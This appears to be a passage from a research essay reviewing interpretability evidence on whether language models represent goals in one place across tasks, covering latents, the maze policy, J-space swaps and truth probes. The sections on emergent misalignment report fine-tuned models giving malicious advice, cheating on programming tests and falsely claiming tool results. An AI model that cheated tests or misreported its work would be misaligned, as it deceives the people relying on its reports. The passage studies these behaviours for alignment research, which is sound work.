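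Limited capacity explains little of this evidence. Howe and Wingate's smallest models were severely short of capacity and still kept separate copies, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of its latents than a smaller model did. The compression argument therefore requires that training can reach a shorter solution, as well as that one exists. Whether training reaches it seems to depend heavily on whether the forms already have something in common. Separate habits within one language share words, which could make them easier to merge than two copies of English. But the formats in the biography experiment also shared words, and the facts still did not end up in one place.

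## Whether goal-related representations are shared across tasks

Goals may behave differently from the facts in the biography experiment, because a model has thousands of facts to learn but could function with one goal. Carlsmith also estimates that several goals take up hardly more capacity than one, so we can't tell from capacity alone how many a model will have. Evidence about goals has to come from representations that direct what a model does, but researchers more often find representations of topics, characters or beliefs.

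### From recognising a concept to pursuing it

Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias and security flaws in code. They caution that knowing about lies is different from telling them. A model needs some representation of deception just to summarise a spy novel or warn a user about a scam.

For several simpler latents, "Scaling Monosemanticity" tests whether the concept is reliably present when the latent fires, and whether changing the latent changes the output to match. Changing the safety-related latents also changed what the model wrote. But neither test distinguishes latents that represent goals from latents that represent topics. If strengthening a power-seeking latent makes a model write about seizing power, the model might be pursuing power or only changing the subject. Some latents fired both on code with a security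 flaw and on general discussion of such flaws, so their activity alone doesn't show whether the model is adding a flaw or describing one.

Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels, from showing that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. Claims at the higher levels require an intervention on the feature and a measured change in behaviour. For goals, the kind of behaviour that changes also matters. Suppose a model negotiates the price of a used car for a buyer. A representation is goal-relevant if weakening it makes the model settle for a worse deal even though it can still identify the cheapest offer. If the model can no longer identify the cheapest offer, the intervention has changed its knowledge. If it reaches the same deal in ruder language, only its style has changed. To show that the goal is shared across tasks, the same intervention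 would also have to make the model accept needlessly high prices when it books flights or orders supplies.

Nobody has reported this kind of test for the latents that Templeton and colleagues linked to safety in Claude 3 Sonnet. They studied one layer of one model after fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning created the latents or whether a model of a different size would share them across more tasks.

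### A small part of the activation with most of the effect

An intervention also has to reach the right part of the activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, shows how small that part can be. The researchers looked for directions that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They estimated how a small change to the activation $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and every later one, $t'$, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

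$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

Multiplying this matrix by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. They compare it to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a shared store that many processes can read.

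To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers swapped the strengths of two of them and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If an activation has strength 3 along "soccer" and 0.5 along "rugby", the swap changes these to 0.5 and 3. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It named soccer without the swap and rugby with it.

The researchers also built a vector for each concept by another method, using the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that concept. They split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They then repeated the swaps with each part, scaling every change to the same size.

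| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The remainder had no effect at all when the researchers held the relevant J-space strengths at their original values.

A part with 6.5 per cent of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so scaling both parts to equal strength amplified it relative to the remainder. The result therefore shows which directions have more effect at equal strength, not at the strengths the model normally uses. The researchers had also chosen the J-space directions for their effect on words, which gives those directions an advantage in naming tasks. Even so, an SAE could reconstruct most of an activation and miss a small component that has a large effect on behaviour, and a representation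 of a goal might be just as small.

The J-space mattered for reasoning as well as naming. Working out how many legs the animal that spins webs has requires the intermediate step "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions with an unspoken step like this, swapping the J-space part of a separately built vector gave the new answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent with the J-space strengths held fixed.

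### A shared place for different contents

A model can use the same J-space direction for several tasks. When researchers swapped the "France" direction for the "China" one, Sonnet 4.5 answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's. The researchers tried 16 tasks across countries, months, animals and number words. The answer for the swapped-in concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose directions were only weakly present beforehand.

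This is evidence of a shared representation of content, but much weaker evidence of a shared goal, since the same place can hold different information at different times. A model might have "checkmate" active there during a game of chess and "apology" active while it drafts a letter. The same later layers could use both, even though the outcomes are unrelated.

One experiment came closer to testing goals because it changed a choice. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. J-space directions for repeating were active in the happy case, and directions for switching were active in the sad one. Exchanging them reversed the choice in both cases. But repeating and switching are plans that a model could use to pursue the same result,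 and the experiment didn't change what the model was trying to achieve.

They also found processing that did not use these shared directions. They gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the name of the language, for example "Spanish" for "French". The model then named French as the language and gave "Bonjour" as its word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another task, the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length. It broke its lines in the right place even though no number was active in the J-space, and swapping numbers there did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping them changed the answer.

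A model can therefore have a general process and a specialised one that use the same information. If goals and habits are split in a similar way, a search of the J-space could find the goals a model reasons about and miss the habits. This is a possibility rather than a finding about motivation, because the experiments covered only eight passages for language and eleven for line length, and the specialised skills were ordinary parts of writing.

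A training experiment in the same study is more relevant to values. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Fine-tuning had made concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" active in the model's J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement, so they affected its conduct as well as its speech. However, the improvement appeared in the kinds of situation that the training covered, so it doesn't show that one value governed unrelated tasks.

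The researchers compared three models on 50 questions with an unspoken step. Swaps gave the new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This suggests that the word directions capture such steps less reliably in the smallest model. These questions tested how models use facts, and the experiments on choices and values did not compare models by size.

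### Two targets in a maze

It is easier to see which outcome a network acts toward when the network moves through mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a piece of cheese. The network takes a small image of the maze as input. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and headed for the top-right corner in others.

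Whether the network went to the cheese or the corner depended on the maze. The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at a fork. Three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The network was more likely to reach the cheese when this distance was shorter, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps between them.

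The result complicates the maze argument of Hubinger and colleagues. The network learned to find its way through mazes in general, as their argument suggests it would, but it used that skill to reach two targets. Both had been useful in training, when heading for the corner also brought the network close to the cheese. The pattern fits shard theory, and Turner supervised the study.

The researchers then looked for where the network represented the cheese's location. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, the strong activations followed the cheese as it moved. To test whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was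 somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations could send the network to a chosen part of the maze. The researchers measured this control by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the route to each target square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. The other ten channels thus added little, although the researchers used weaker edits when they changed all eleven. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other circuits that track the cheese.

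Eleven channels represent a single piece of cheese, so counting representations can overstate the number of goals. A dictionary can also inflate the count by splitting one representation into several latents. The duplicate channels also show that a trained network does not always represent a target with as few units as possible.

It is less clear that these channels represent a goal by the standard of the car negotiation. Moving a bright spot in a channel resembles moving the cheese, so the edit may change the network's representation of the maze without changing its goal. A second set of interventions has the same problem. The researchers computed a vector by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but often had the same effect as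 hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the network more likely to go to the cheese.

They built another vector by altering the maze so that the network could reach a higher square near the top right. Adding this vector drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the network away. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, both effects appeared. The two targets therefore seem to have at least partly separate representations. The best evidence that the network has two goals is still its behaviour in unedited mazes.

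Langosco and colleagues trained the network from the start by reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning. They trained 15 networks, varying how far from the corner the cheese could be during training. The choice between cheese and corner followed mostly similar patterns across the networks. All 15 were the same size and did the same task, so they provide no evidence about how model size affects goals or whether a goal would carry over from mazes to another task.

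### A persona that spreads from one subject to others

Training a language model on one subject can change its behaviour on many others. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on code with security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to bad advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong.

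Fine-tuning made the model broadly misaligned with every incorrect dataset and with none of the correct ones. After fine-tuning on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another model, o3-mini, although a reward contains much less information than a written answer. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy" character in their written reasoning.

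To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of the original model, before any fine-tuning. They applied the same SAE to the later versions and ranked the latents by how much more active they had become on 44 test questions. They then strengthened each of the top 1,000 in turn and kept the ten that most increased misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

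The latent with the largest effect, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was more active in every misaligned model they examined than in any of the aligned ones. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better, whether their training data had been about code, health or cars.

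This representation is shared across subjects, and changing it changes the model's behaviour. It is best described as a persona, because strengthening it made the model write like a comically evil character, and a character combines a style with opinions and aims. The researchers scored written replies for malicious intent and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power did not count by itself. They didn't test whether the models worked towards the same harmful outcome in multi-step tasks, so the results can't distinguish a goal from a habit of speaking like a villain.

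The persona was also only part of the change. Six of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm, mockery or understatement, and different training data activated different combinations. Latents for sarcasm became more active after training on obviously bad advice, and one for understatement did after training on subtly bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas strengthening a latent for satire could.

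Feature splitting could explain why there are several such latents, whose directions were more alike than those of random latents. But pieces of a single representation would not obviously have such different effects on behaviour, so the model probably represents some of these personas separately. Repeating the analysis with smaller and larger dictionaries would help check this.

A further experiment supports the idea that general traits and narrow habits can coexist. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on either correct health advice or secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.5 per cent with health advice and 0.1 per cent with secure code. By the end of retraining, however, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one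 trained on secure code, so some of the narrow habit remained after the broad misalignment had gone.

Experiments on cheating in programming tests give another reason to doubt that all bad behaviour has one source. GPT-4o models fine-tuned to cheat scored zero on the main misalignment test, but they more often claimed to have results from tools they couldn't use. The toxic persona latent was more active in these models than in models trained not to cheat. But strengthening that latent in the original model did not increase the false claims about tools, while strengthening a deception latent did.

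Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches the model many personas and that fine-tuning amplifies the ones that make wrong answers more likely, which also changes the model's other behaviour. Their evidence supports part of this account, because the toxic persona latent fires on ordinary training text and strengthening it is enough to change the original model's behaviour. But an SAE trained only on the original model has no latents for directions that fine-tuning may have added. It could detect that an existing representation became stronger but miss a new one.

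If they are right, the broad change needn't mean that the model lacked room for a narrow rule about car advice. Training may strengthen an existing persona because that is the easiest way to make wrong answers more likely. The experiments on copies of English also suggest this, since sharing there depended on existing links.

Wang and colleagues looked inside only GPT-4o, so they don't compare models of different sizes. They cite Turner and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment in small open models, including a 14-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. This shows that the behaviour doesn't require a very large model, but it doesn't show whether larger models rely more on a shared persona.

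### Truth in models of three sizes

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compares model sizes, though for a belief instead of a goal. It tests whether LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters represent the truth of a statement in the same way regardless of topic. The simple test statements came in sets, such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons between two numbers. Some sets repeated the statements from another set with "not" added.

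The models of different sizes differed most clearly on number comparisons. One set contained statements that one number was larger than another, and a second set contained statements that one number was smaller. The researchers plotted each model's activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the smallest model, statements grouped by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the middle model, true and false statements separated in both sets, but in opposite directions. In the largest model, they separated in the same direction.

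Linear probes gave similar results. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on one or two datasets and tested them on the others. The probes transferred better in the larger models. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about Spanish words, though the two subjects have little in common.

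The middle model could still have a common direction for truth that the plots hide. If it also represents a property that goes with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other, and that property varies more than truth does, the plots will show opposite directions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction in early layers, and their negated versions separated in the opposite direction. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and finally aligned. A comparison of models at one layer each could therefore also partly reflect how far each model's processing has progressed by that layer.

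To check whether the models use the direction, the researchers added it to the activations for false statements and subtracted it from those for true ones. The model then had to label each statement. Let $D$ be its probability of answering "true" minus its probability of answering "false", averaged over statements. The effect of the change on false statements is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, changed}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}} .$$

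If $D$ is normally $-0.6$ for false statements and $0.6$ for true ones, and the change raises $D$ for false statements to $0.3$, the effect is $0.9/1.2$, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it does true ones. The table shows results for statements about Spanish words, using directions that run from the average false statement to the average true one in each training set. In the last row, the training text made no factual claims, and the direction ran from text with an unlikely last word to text with a likely one.

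| Training set | 13 billion: false to true | 13 billion: true to false | 70 billion: false to true | 70 billion: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

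Only the directions from the combined number comparisons had a clearly larger effect in both columns for the bigger model. The directions from city statements worked slightly less well in that model. When Marks and Tegmark used logistic regression to find the directions instead, the effects were larger in the bigger model for every training set. How much more widely the representation of truth seems to be shared across tasks as models grow therefore depends partly on how the directions are found.

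The last row also complicates the interpretation, because probes trained on likely and unlikely text were poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones across the other sets, but their direction still changed many of the model's labels. The true statements about Spanish words were usually also more likely than the false ones, so an intervention could work there without isolating truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from related properties such as "commonly believed".

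With those reservations, the study suggests that a belief-like representation applies to more subjects in larger models, even though these models have more room to represent subjects separately. Marks and Tegmark didn't fine-tune the models to produce this representation. Sharing across languages also increased with size in the Claude models.

Finding that a model uses the same direction to represent truth across tasks doesn't show that it also shares goal representations across them. A model that answers medical questions truthfully and bluffs at poker has to represent what is true in both cases. It could use the same direction for both even though its goals differ.
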